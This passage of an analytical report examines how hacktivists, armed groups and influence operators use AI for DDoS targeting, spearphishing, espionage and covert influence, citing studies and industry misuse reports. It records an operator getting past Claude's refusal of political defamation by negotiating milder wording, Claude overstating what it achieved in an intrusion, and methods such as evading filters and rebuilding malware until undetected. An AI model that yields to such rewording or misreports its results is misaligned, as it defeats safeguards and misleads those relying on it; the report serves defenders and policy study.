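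The true rate could be higher, because a victim may not report that its website was down for ten minutes. The figures also include attacks that groups claimed but may never have carried out, which would make real attacks look less effective than they are. A short interruption at a critical time, such as election day, can also matter more than a long one at another time.

A newer edition, ENISA (2026), covers the calendar year 2025. It includes 8,257 incidents, according to *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026).

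| | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of all kinds | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| Share that were DDoS attacks | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Number of DDoS attacks (calculated) | About 3,740 | About 4,240 |

ENISA recorded slightly more DDoS attacks in the later period, but their share of all incidents fell by a third because it recorded many more incidents of other kinds. The two periods overlap by six months, and part of the increase may come from changes in what ENISA collected, so the table is poor evidence of a trend. DDoS remained the most common type of incident in both periods. It accounted for 81.8 per cent of incidents against public administration in 2025.

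### Why groups continue, and why their claims are unreliable

An attack that fails to interrupt a website can still help a group achieve its aims if people hear about it. Boutemeur and colleagues think NoName057(16)'s many attacks and few outages support the idea that its campaign is partly an information operation, meant to influence what people believe. The group times its attacks to political news. It attacked Belgian election websites for seven days in a row after Belgium promised Ukraine military equipment.

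Elections attract such attacks because voters and journalists are already worried about interference. CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, found in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* that attackers had targeted eight national elections in or near the EU. In most of them, pro-Russian groups that the team calls "supposed hacktivists" launched DDoS attacks. Flooding a party's website with traffic may make people doubt the result, even though it doesn't change any votes.

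Groups that want attention have a reason to exaggerate their attacks. They often post evidence that a website could not be reached from certain countries, but the owner may have blocked foreign visitors to keep the site available to local users. A screenshot of an error page doesn't show how long the problem lasted or who caused it. Boutemeur and colleagues also found people impersonating NoName057(16), so the name on a claim can be false.

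In autumn 2026, unknown attackers interfered with commercial freezers in Europe and the United States. NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, a group known for tampering with industrial controllers, took credit. Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, found that the groups claimed responsibility only after somebody else had suggested they were behind the attacks, and offered no evidence. Punto Informatico reports that several security experts think the attackers were Iranian. The BBC nevertheless reported the groups' claim, which gave them international publicity for attacks they may have had no part in.

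Some attacks are large even if the claims about them are doubtful. In August 2026, Norway's digitalisation agency faced the largest DDoS attack it had recorded. Abdullahi (2026), in *Pro-Russian Hackers Claim Norway's Biggest-Ever Government Cyberattack*, reports that a pro-Russian group claimed the attack and linked it to Norway's support for Ukraine. The agency runs the login system for many public services, so an outage there could affect many of them at once.

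### The Iran war of 2026

Hacktivists began claiming attacks on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. By 2 March the security company Radware had counted about 150 claimed DDoS attacks on some 110 organisations. Keymous+, NoName057(16) and DieNet made most of these claims. Unit 42 estimated that about 60 groups, including pro-Russian ones, were active by that date.

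Keymous+ and NoName057(16) had been attacking European websites for some time, so they already had the means to launch more attacks. They also had experience taking up other groups' causes. In July 2024, pro-Russian and pro-Palestinian groups announced an alliance called the Holy League, reportedly with 70 members. Boutemeur and colleagues describe how the alliance attacked Spain after Spanish police arrested people linked to DDoSia, and how NoName057(16) then claimed attacks on Israeli organisations as a gesture of thanks. Keymous+ may also have had a commercial motive. ENISA considers it a group for hire, and attacks during a widely watched war could advertise its services.

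Neither count shows whether any of these groups used AI. Radware's count relies on the groups' own announcements, which seldom reveal how an attack worked or whether it succeeded. Better evidence would have to come from inside a group, like the ARTEX databases that Check Point read. The speed of the mobilisation is not evidence of AI use either, since groups with a botnet, a following or a subscription can change targets within hours.

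### What AI adds

There is little evidence so far that AI has changed hacktivists' DDoS attacks. Boutemeur and colleagues mention reports of groups using AI to make their attacks more intense but describe no case. Some ARTEX operators also ordered such attacks, but probably for money.

AI probably helps least with writing the attack program, because a beginner can already use DDoSia or rent a service for a few dollars. It may help more with choosing targets. Somebody has to draw up NoName057(16)'s daily list of 50 targets, and a small group may not have anyone with the time or language skills. An agent could follow the political news in several countries, find the organisations involved and look for unprotected websites. It could also look for the pages that put the most load on a server, which would let a group do more with the machines it has.

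An agent could also help a group adapt during an attack. Defenders filter out malicious traffic by looking for patterns that distinguish it from ordinary visitors. If the filter blocked its requests, the agent could vary them until some got through, much as ARTEX changes a request that a website has refused. But defenders also use automated systems, and a large filtering company sees attacks on thousands of customers, while a small group's agent would learn only from its own attempts.

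A model can write a better program for 400 volunteers, but it can't increase the bandwidth of their home connections. AI could still help a group get more bandwidth by breaking into machines that have it. Agents already steal credentials for cloud services, and in the earlier example 1,000 cloud servers could send 125 times as much traffic as the volunteers. Investigators have not publicly tied such a botnet to hacktivists using AI agents, and the recent growth in hijacked servers could have other causes.

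Better targeting can help a group interrupt more services without extra traffic. Suppose a group makes 1,000 attacks a year and 2 per cent of them, or 20, interrupt a service. If AI helps the group find weaker targets and the success rate rises to 4 per cent, it gets 40 interruptions with the same traffic. If AI instead lets the group attack twice as many websites with the same machines, it might also get 40, provided it doesn't make the extra attacks at the same time as the others. If it does, each website receives half as much traffic, so a smaller share of the attacks will probably succeed.

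A group that mainly wants publicity may not care much about this difference. It can already claim 1,000 attacks and leave others to determine which ones had any effect. It might gain more from using a model to write convincing announcements in the language of each country it attacks.

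## Spearphishing and espionage

A group that wants to read an official's messages needs access to the official's phone or email account, and it often starts with a deceptive message. Spearphishers tailor that message to the target, which takes much more effort than sending the same email to thousands of people. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spearphishing makes up only 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but plays a part in 66 per cent of data breaches.

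### The parts of a spearphishing attack

The attacker first researches the target, and AI agents can do most of this work if the target has a public profile. In *When LLMs Go Online* (2024), up to 95.9 per cent of the personal data that agents with web access collected was correct. But when Czybik and colleagues searched the web for the email addresses of a German university's 7,741 employees, they found information on only 52 per cent of them. The share is probably lower among soldiers and intelligence officers, who have reason to keep their names off the web, so automated research may help an insurgent group less than it helps a criminal.

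A spearphishing message has to sound as if it came from someone the target might expect to hear from. Attackers used to need a writer who knew the target's language, profession and manners. Language models now write fluently in many languages and can imitate the tone of a colleague or a conference organiser.

Some targets reply before clicking on anything, and some operations depend on weeks of friendly messages. An AI agent could hold many such conversations at once and keep notes on what each false persona has told each target. Little is known about how well this works, because the main experiments have tested single emails. A suspicious target might ask for a video call to check who they are talking to, though criminals have already used live deepfake video to pass identity checks.

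Finally, the target has to do something that gives the attacker access, such as entering a password, approving a sign-in or installing an app. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that had automated much of this stage. Its AI workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins, and a person stepped in mainly to refine them. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a long-established hacking group, so these operators had experience that few non-state groups could match.

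### Experiments on people

In the best-known experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people recruited around universities with a $5 gift card or donation (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would try to deceive them. They were randomly assigned to four groups. An ordinary spam email persuaded 12 per cent of the control group to click, while an email by human experts persuaded 54 per cent of another group. AI that researched each person and wrote to them without help also persuaded 54 per cent, and a similar 56 per cent clicked when a person checked the AI's work.

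Each group had about 25 members, so the gap between 12 and 54 per cent is about 11 people. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the groups were too small to show whether AI was somewhat better or worse than the experts. The comparison with experts also favoured AI, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while AI tailored each message. The experiment is good evidence that automated spearphishing was already practical in 2024.

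Czybik and colleagues published a much larger field experiment in August 2026. They sent emails to the university's employees as part of its security training and counted how many clicked the link.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human author | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI author | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored, AI author | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
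| Tailored, human author | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The rates in the table are shares of emails delivered, whereas the 10.0 per cent that Czybik and colleagues give for AI-tailored emails is a share of emails sent.

The researchers conclude that tailoring by AI multiplied the click rate by 2.7, but this probably overstates the effect. Everyone who received a tailored email had some information online, while most of those who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online. Click rates in the subgroups ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent and averaged about 6 per cent. Tailoring by AI therefore almost doubled the click rate among people with information online.

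The AI's emails had a click rate of 6.3 per cent among people with the most information about them online, compared with over 12 per cent among those with little or moderate information. The models used facts directly when they had only a few, but paraphrased and drifted off the subject when they had many. People with large public profiles may also be more cautious, although they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails.

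The human author, a senior security researcher, did much better than AI given the same information. With only 99 emails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 per cent, but even 17 per cent is well above AI's result. This doesn't mean that AI has become worse at deception since 2024, because Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models on their own hardware, and the employees had been warned about a week before the first emails. An attacker with a stronger model and unsuspecting victims would probably do better. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, though this may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

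Neither experiment measured what happened after people clicked a link. Some will become suspicious before they enter a password, and a stolen password may be useless if the account requires a second form of identification.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why tailoring works. The researchers used an OpenAI model to write emails to 180 American workers, who knew that the messages were simulated. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The researchers then added the person's name and job title, then their duties, and finally a colleague and a shared project. With each step, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28 per cent, so the three steps together roughly doubled the odds. If 20 per cent of people said they would click on the least personal email, about 34 per cent would say so for the most personal one.

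Wrong or vague details made people suspicious, however, so an attacker who gets a colleague's name wrong may do worse than one who leaves it out. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, AI researched the wrong person in 4 per cent of cases. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people considered AI emails based on social media posts more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. Survey answers are weaker evidence than how people act on emails in their inboxes, but both kinds of study support the same conclusion.

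### Why lower costs bring in new targets

An attacker has reason to write to somebody only if the expected gain is greater than the cost of the message. The least that a target must be worth is therefore:

Break-even value = cost per message ÷ chance that the message gives useful access

Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to research a person and write an email by hand. That costs $3.10 at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which they use for an attacker in a low-wage country. The automated version cost about five cents, including a share of the price of the domain it was sent from. The chances of success below are invented, but their ratio of about 2.4 to 1 in favor of the human author matches what Czybik and colleagues measured.

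| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | $3.10 | $0.05 |
| Chance of useful access (invented) | 2.4% | 1% |
| Break-even value | $129 | $5 |

If a junior clerk's mailbox is worth $50 to an attacker, a phishing email written by hand would lose money on average, while an automated one would bring in ten times its cost. The same applies to drivers, conscripts and officials' relatives, whom attackers would rarely have bothered to research individually.

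The difference shrinks if the human author works quickly. The researcher in Czybik and colleagues' study spent only seven minutes on each email, which would lower the break-even value for handwritten emails to about $27 and make the clerk worth emailing by either method. Volunteers might prefer to count hours rather than dollars. At 34 minutes per email and a 2.4 per cent chance of success, a volunteer would work for about 24 hours per success. An automated system would need 100 emails per success, which the single graphics card used by Czybik and colleagues could produce in 75 minutes.

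Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building the system at 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000, and calculated that a criminal would need more than 10,000 targets to recover it under their middle assumptions. By that standard, a group interested in one ministry with 200 employees would do better to write its emails by hand. But coding agents have probably made such systems much cheaper to build since 2024, and a political group may value one minister's correspondence far more than a criminal would.

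Each extra message also raises a spy's risk of detection, because any recipient may report it and alert the whole organisation. Criminals can then move on to other victims, but a group that needs to stay inside one particular ministry has good reason to send fewer emails than it could.

### Hamas and Arid Viper

Armed groups were spying on people through their phones well before AI could help them. In 2020 the Israeli army said Hamas had approached its soldiers on social media using six fake profiles of young women. The people behind the profiles befriended soldiers and then suggested a photo-sharing app that contained spyware. According to Security Affairs' *IDF soldiers tricked into installing malicious apps by Hamas operatives*, the operation infected dozens of soldiers' phones.

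This took a lot of human work. Hamas had to maintain profiles on several platforms and write in Hebrew that The Daily Beast's *Inside the Cyber Honey Traps of Hamas* calls passable and slang-filled. The personas claimed to be recent immigrants to explain their mistakes, and some claimed to be deaf to avoid phone calls, as SecurityWeek reported. Women working for Hamas still recorded a few short voice messages. The group also altered the profile photos so image searches would not find the originals. A language model could now write the Hebrew without mistakes, and other AI tools could supply the voices and faces.

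The three apps gave Hamas control of a phone's camera and microphone and access to its location, contacts and text messages, according to The National. Similar apps in 2018 exposed pictures and phone numbers belonging to soldiers stationed near the border, Security Affairs reported. The army said the 2020 operation caused no significant breach of information. It had reason to play down the damage, but it had also detected the operation and disabled the servers behind it.

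Security companies attribute several of these operations to Arid Viper, a group of Arabic-speaking hackers with links to Hamas. The Hacker News' *Operation Bearded Barbie* (2022) describes a months-long campaign against prominent Israelis in defence, police and emergency services. The campaign used Windows and Android spyware that was new to researchers, so the group must have had capable programmers or access to them. By 2024 Arid Viper was probably also spying on people in Egypt and the Palestinian territories. The Next Web's *Hackers linked to Hamas tied to cyberespionage via Android spyware in Palestine* (2024) reports on five campaigns there that used websites imitating those of real apps.

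*Hackers Pose as IDF to Sneak Spyware Onto Israelis' Phones* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a more recent operation, in which text messages offered Israelis a fake version of the official rocket-warning app. The fake app collected their locations, messages, passwords and contacts. During a war almost anyone in Israel might want such an app, so the attackers needed one convincing message instead of weeks of conversation to build a friendship. Particle News notes that the number of infected phones is unknown and that the link to Arid Viper is tentative.

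### Hezbollah and the Houthis

Hezbollah has used the same approach. In 2018 the Czech intelligence service BIS said it had helped shut down servers belonging to Hezbollah hackers, who had used Facebook profiles of attractive women to persuade people to install a messaging app containing spyware.

Three years later the Israeli security company ClearSky described a more ambitious operation by a group it linked to Hezbollah. The hackers had broken into about 250 servers in several countries, many of them at telecommunications and internet companies. They used known flaws that the servers' owners had not fixed, so they did not need to deceive anyone. Telecommunications companies hold call records and customer data, which can show who is in contact with whom. The group had attracted little notice for several years, so it seems that at least one armed movement could stay hidden without AI. It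 also had a powerful sponsor in Iran, though outsiders cannot tell how much Iran helped.

The operations linked to the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, were simpler. Lookout (2024), a phone security company, traced spyware called GuardZoo back to October 2019. Its makers had adapted an older program written by others and distributed it through WhatsApp and direct downloads. The Washington Times (2024) reports that GuardZoo's disguises included a religious app and apps with the emblems of the Yemeni and Saudi armed forces. The spyware copied photos, documents and files of marked locations and routes, which could show an opposing army where a unit had been or planned to go.

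The Record's *Spyware attributed to pro-Houthi hackers used against militaries across Middle East* puts the number of victims at about 450. The Washington Times gives the same figure as a count of internet addresses. A phone can use several addresses over time, so the number of people may be smaller. Lookout considered the attackers Houthi-aligned because their targets matched Houthi interests, but could not link them to any group it already knew.

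Another pro-Houthi group, OilAlpha, spied on aid organisations, according to Recorded Future (2024). Its malicious apps stole login details from organisations including CARE International and the Norwegian Refugee Council. Recorded Future thinks the group may have wanted to control how aid was distributed. An armed movement that governs territory can use such information even if the information has no military value.

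Most of these operations relied on a believable story and a working app. Only the attack on the telecommunications companies is known to have depended on software flaws. This supports Smeets's view that exploits matter less than people. AI would therefore have helped these groups mainly by doing the work of additional fluent writers.

### A campaign that AI mostly ran

AI can also do much of the spying that follows the first break-in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

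The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack among several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and copied data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value. The operator then needed five to 20 minutes to decide what to keep.

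Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, including whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into the network, and what to take. It is not entirely clear whether a "campaign" means the attack on one target or on all 30, but Anthropic also says the operators began campaigns by entering a target, which suggests it means one.

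Claude often overstated what it had achieved. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

Three academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* doubted Anthropic's account for different reasons. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the figure of 90 per cent hard to accept and thought existing frameworks and scripts could have saved as much labour. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many details were plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but worried about how much of the coordination AI had done. Ajao and Mitrokotsa were concerned about the effects of such automation even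 if Anthropic had exaggerated it.

Others questioned the company's evidence and motives. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that the security specialist Dan Tentler refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else. The Stack quotes complaints that the report gave defenders no technical traces to look for in their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Meta competed with Anthropic and released open-weight models, so it also had an interest in the argument.

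The FBI and Check Point have since described agents doing similar work in other attacks, so it is no longer hard to believe that AI could coordinate an intrusion. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is still uncertain because Anthropic did not explain how it counted the work. A simple count of operations would give a routine scan as much weight as the decision to attack a ministry.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was now working this way. Its examples include a hacktivist who used stolen API keys to sustain a campaign against several victims. The company judged that this would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The hacktivist resembles a small political group more closely than any state-backed team does. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so they do not show how many hacktivists can do the same.

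### What a group would still lack

The Chinese operators worked for a state that could use whatever they stole. Anthropic found signs that they passed their access to other teams for longer-term work. A small group has no other teams, so it would have to maintain the access, read the material and act on it itself.

AI can do more and more of the work of reading collected data. The Russian group used it to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In Mali, a single consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiled files on people from mobile phone data, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). That work might once have taken a department. But the consultant had data from the country's mobile operators, which an insurgent group would first have to steal.

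Translating and sorting documents is easier than judging them. Someone has to know whether an army's plan is current, whether its author had any authority and whether the other side might have planted it. The model's mistakes make this harder. An operator can check a password by trying it, but a group might not discover that a reported troop movement is false until it has sent fighters to the wrong place.

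To stay hidden, the Russian group's agents checked whether security software recognised their malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Armed groups that could copy this method would remove one common cause of discovery. It would not have helped the people behind GuardZoo, whose list of victims became public because they had left their server's logs unsecured. It also does not hide an agent's noisy behaviour inside a network.

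The choice of model also affects secrecy. Anthropic could reconstruct the Chinese campaign because the operators used its service, and it banned their accounts over ten days. An open-weight model avoids this risk but is about half a year behind the best closed models. That lag hardly matters for writing phishing emails, since Czybik and colleagues got one person in ten to click on emails written by small models. It matters more for a long intrusion against a well-defended army or ministry.

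Larger movements are better placed than small cells to benefit from AI. Hamas and Hezbollah already have intelligence staff who know their opponents and have years of practice running false identities. With AI, they could approach many more people and process more of the information they steal. A cell of five people could send just as many emails, but it might have nobody who could tell which replies were worth pursuing.

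## Covert influence

A covert influence operation tries to change what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes such operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who conceal their identity or intentions. A video that Islamic State publishes under its own name is open propaganda, even if everything in it is false. If the group's supporters posted the same message while posing as a local news service or as worried parents, it would be covert influence. Covert influence can reach people who would reject anything published under the group's name, though it doesn't build that name as open propaganda does. Spearphishers also use false identities, but to get into someone's account.

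### The parts of an operation

Covert influence campaigns used to need paid writers, translators and people to run fake accounts. AI now does most of the writing and translation, and some of the work of running accounts and measuring results. It helps least with distribution, because groups still have to find an audience themselves.

An influence operation needs personas, the false people or organisations that deliver its message. Older bot farms employed people to run their personas, and The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) notes that repetitive habits made these farms easier to detect. AI can give each persona its own face, life story and writing style. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites credited their articles to invented journalists, and more than 250 fake X accounts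 commented on them. Accounts still need phone numbers, internet addresses and a believable history, though software can manage some of that.

One person can now produce the content for a covert influence campaign. An operator in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and used a second program to schedule the finished videos. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work. AI can also imitate voices. Google's analysts suspected voice cloning in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign whose videos imitate real journalism, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*.

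Much of this content is poor. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study of well-documented campaigns for the research company Graphika, found that AI had helped operators produce more content faster, but not better content. One Russian network published articles that still contained instructions to the model. A Chinese network disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN but left the CGTN logo on some of the pictures. These mistakes reflect careless operators more than limits of the technology. In a study cited by The Regulatory Review, people could not tell AI-generated election disinformation from real journalism in more than half of cases.

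Translation was a bottleneck for jihadist groups in particular. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article for the Singapore research institute RSIS, Yeo (2026) recalls that the Indonesian ideologue Aman Abdurrahman made his reputation in prison by translating Arabic texts by al-Qaeda and Islamic State. A model can translate such texts in minutes, and LKM's sites published in about 20 languages. But Aman's readers also trusted his religious authority, which a translation program does not have.

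An influence operation has to buy advertisements, pay influencers, get articles into real newspapers or own a media outlet to distribute its content. Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic, carried their content. Hezbollah and the Houthis have their own television channels, but a small cell has no comparable outlet.

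Engagement means replying to real people and liking or sharing their posts. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes an earlier commercial operation in which more than 100 personas interacted with thousands of real accounts. Claude wrote for the personas and decided when they should engage.

Finally, operators measure their results, often badly. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company, used Claude to build dashboards that counted the views and likes its fake accounts generated. One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. Operators who report to a client or a superior have a reason to present such numbers as success.

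### Synthetic media by jihadist groups

The best-known jihadist use of AI is the synthetic news bulletin. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that Islamic State's Afghanistan-based Khorasan branch made such bulletins after gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024. Two months later, a computer-generated newsreader presented a bulletin about an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. The branch has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. Sympathisers also make media in Islamic State's name, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the organisation produced a particular video.

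A group can use a synthetic newsreader to present the same bulletin in several languages without a human presenter whom police could identify or arrest. These bulletins conceal who made them, but they are mostly open propaganda because viewers can see which side they support.

There is less evidence on al-Qaeda. CSIS repeats a report that at least one affiliated group offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits. This shows interest, but it does not show that anyone followed the guide or that it worked. According to Yeo, the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism thought that al-Furqan, an Islamic State media outlet, had used AI in August 2023 to transcribe and translate the announcement of a new leader.

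AI may also help extremists keep material online. Large platforms share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images, videos and texts, so that when one platform identifies a file, the others can remove copies. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shared database held more than 2.3 million fingerprints by early 2024. Yeo warns that AI could produce so many slightly different versions of a file that the system could not keep up. The 43 specialists consulted for the paper expected attackers to have the advantage at first, but thought defenders would later use AI to find harmful material at the same scale.

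### Influence for hire

A group that can't run an influence operation itself can pay a company to do it. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI and two universities predicted that language models would lower costs, bring in new kinds of actors and help propagandists for hire. Several later cases fit that prediction.

Anthropic judged that LKM's websites took whichever side suited the customer. The sites sometimes carried the same news story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. They published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly supporting its government. Anthropic could not determine who paid for them.

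BBS offered its clients more, including a platform that combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, using divisions over race, religion and royalty. It also ran a fake news site and produced false intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician. Claude refused some requests, including one it identified as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued.

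Private groups can also be customers for influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader whom the Argentine authorities had arrested. Russian speakers worked with someone in Pakistan who may have been hired. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. It is unclear who Rudnev's defenders were, but they had a grievance and some money, and they ran a campaign in Spanish from several countries at once.

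The cost of influence operations varies widely. The same OpenAI report covers Rybar, a pro-Russian media network that proposed interference projects in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. That would pay for local agents and large events as well as posts. At the other extreme, a marketer in Kenya used the same template to produce batches of 50 political posts and to advertise shops.

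None of these investigations identified a terrorist or insurgent group as a client. A registered company would take a serious legal risk by accepting such a client, though a group could hide behind an intermediary. LKM's case suggests that even investigators with access to the seller's conversations may not learn who the client is.

### Agents that run many personas

Someone running 50 accounts gets tired and forgets what each has said, so one persona may mention a wife in March and claim to be single in May. An agent that keeps notes, as in spearphishing, would avoid such slips, so one operator could in principle run hundreds of consistent personas. Several agents could also divide the work. AI CERTs, a certification company, describes a University of Southern California simulation in which agents given only the goal of supporting a candidate developed a joint strategy by themselves. The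 simulation had no human audience, so it is evidence that agents can coordinate, but not that they can persuade people.

Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that would profile individuals and tailor messages to them on a large scale. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company seemed to be using AI to build operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Three months later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a sophisticated campaign in practice.

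A smaller case from 2026 comes closer. Anthropic tied it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an exiled opposition movement that once used armed force against the Iranian government. At least four of the people involved worked for the official media of its political wing. The network had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told the agent it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI. The network also profiled people inside Iran by city, age, political views and arrest history.

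The agent kept its instructions between sessions and could produce content without someone directing each one. But the network also had managers, people who corrected the agent's output and a committee that approved it, so the agent had not replaced the organisation. The operation also relied on the trust that a real person had built up over years, whereas an invented persona would have to earn that trust first.

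Yeo's main argument is about "agentic proselytisers", AI agents that would find people vulnerable to extremism, befriend them through false personas and lead them into private groups. Human recruiters already do this, but each can befriend only so many people. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State, built a following on Facebook and Telegram through informal, personal contact, and his influence reportedly helped radicalise people involved in a 2016 attack on a bar. An AI agent with the same informal manner could talk to thousands of people at once.

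Organised radicalisation by chatbot is a forecast, and Yeo says there is no evidence of it yet. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that encouraged him. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. In both cases, no group had used the chatbots to seek the users out, and Yeo thinks the chatbots reinforced beliefs that the users already held.

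Investigators have seen parts of Yeo's scenario separately. The MEK-aligned network automated profiling and conversation. In another case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude for several days to approach people in Syria and offer them money for information about Uyghur fighters. Claude suggested whom to approach, drafted messages in the local dialect and translated replies as they arrived, but refused to create false personas on a large scale. A person directed this operation, which aimed to recruit informers rather than believers.

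An extremist group would also have to trust the agent with its security. CSIS points out that recruiters often meet people in person to strengthen their commitment. These meetings also let recruiters judge whether someone is sincere. An agent that befriended a thousand strangers would probably befriend some police officers, and the group would still need someone to tell them apart from the real recruits.

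### Whether more content means more influence

Companies that remove influence operations often rate them on the six-category Breakout Scale. An operation in Category 1 stays within one community on one platform, while one in Category 4 has reached the mainstream media. Categories 5 and 6 cover operations that prominent people amplify or that have consequences such as a change of policy or violence. The table gives ratings for operations by companies, individuals and an exiled movement. The Argentine rating comes from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

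| Operation | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| LKM's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| BBS's platform in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| MEK-aligned network | Impersonation, synthetic spokespeople and networks of accounts | 2 |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| Campaign for Rudnev in Argentina | Short articles and comments | 4 (low end) |

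Output and reach are only loosely related. LKM published thousands of articles that hardly anyone read. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions each, but it got a few articles into regional newspapers. The ratings are also a rough measure. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category 3 because its videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them.

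An accidental experiment gives better evidence of how much a post's reach depends on the account's following. A user connected to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The bigger account therefore had about 725 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views. AI could easily write the more than 2,600 posts the smaller account would need to match it at 57 views each, but the same few followers would see most of them.

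The operation with the highest rating also relied little on AI for its content. In October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. They also ran a fake research centre. Much of its published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). This operation and an Iranian one in the same report both succeeded by getting real institutions to vouch for them. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

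These reports cover only operations that companies caught, some before they had an audience. Better-hidden operations may reach more people. Large view counts, however, can overstate an operation's influence. A pro-Chinese network of YouTube channels collected 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of real engagement.

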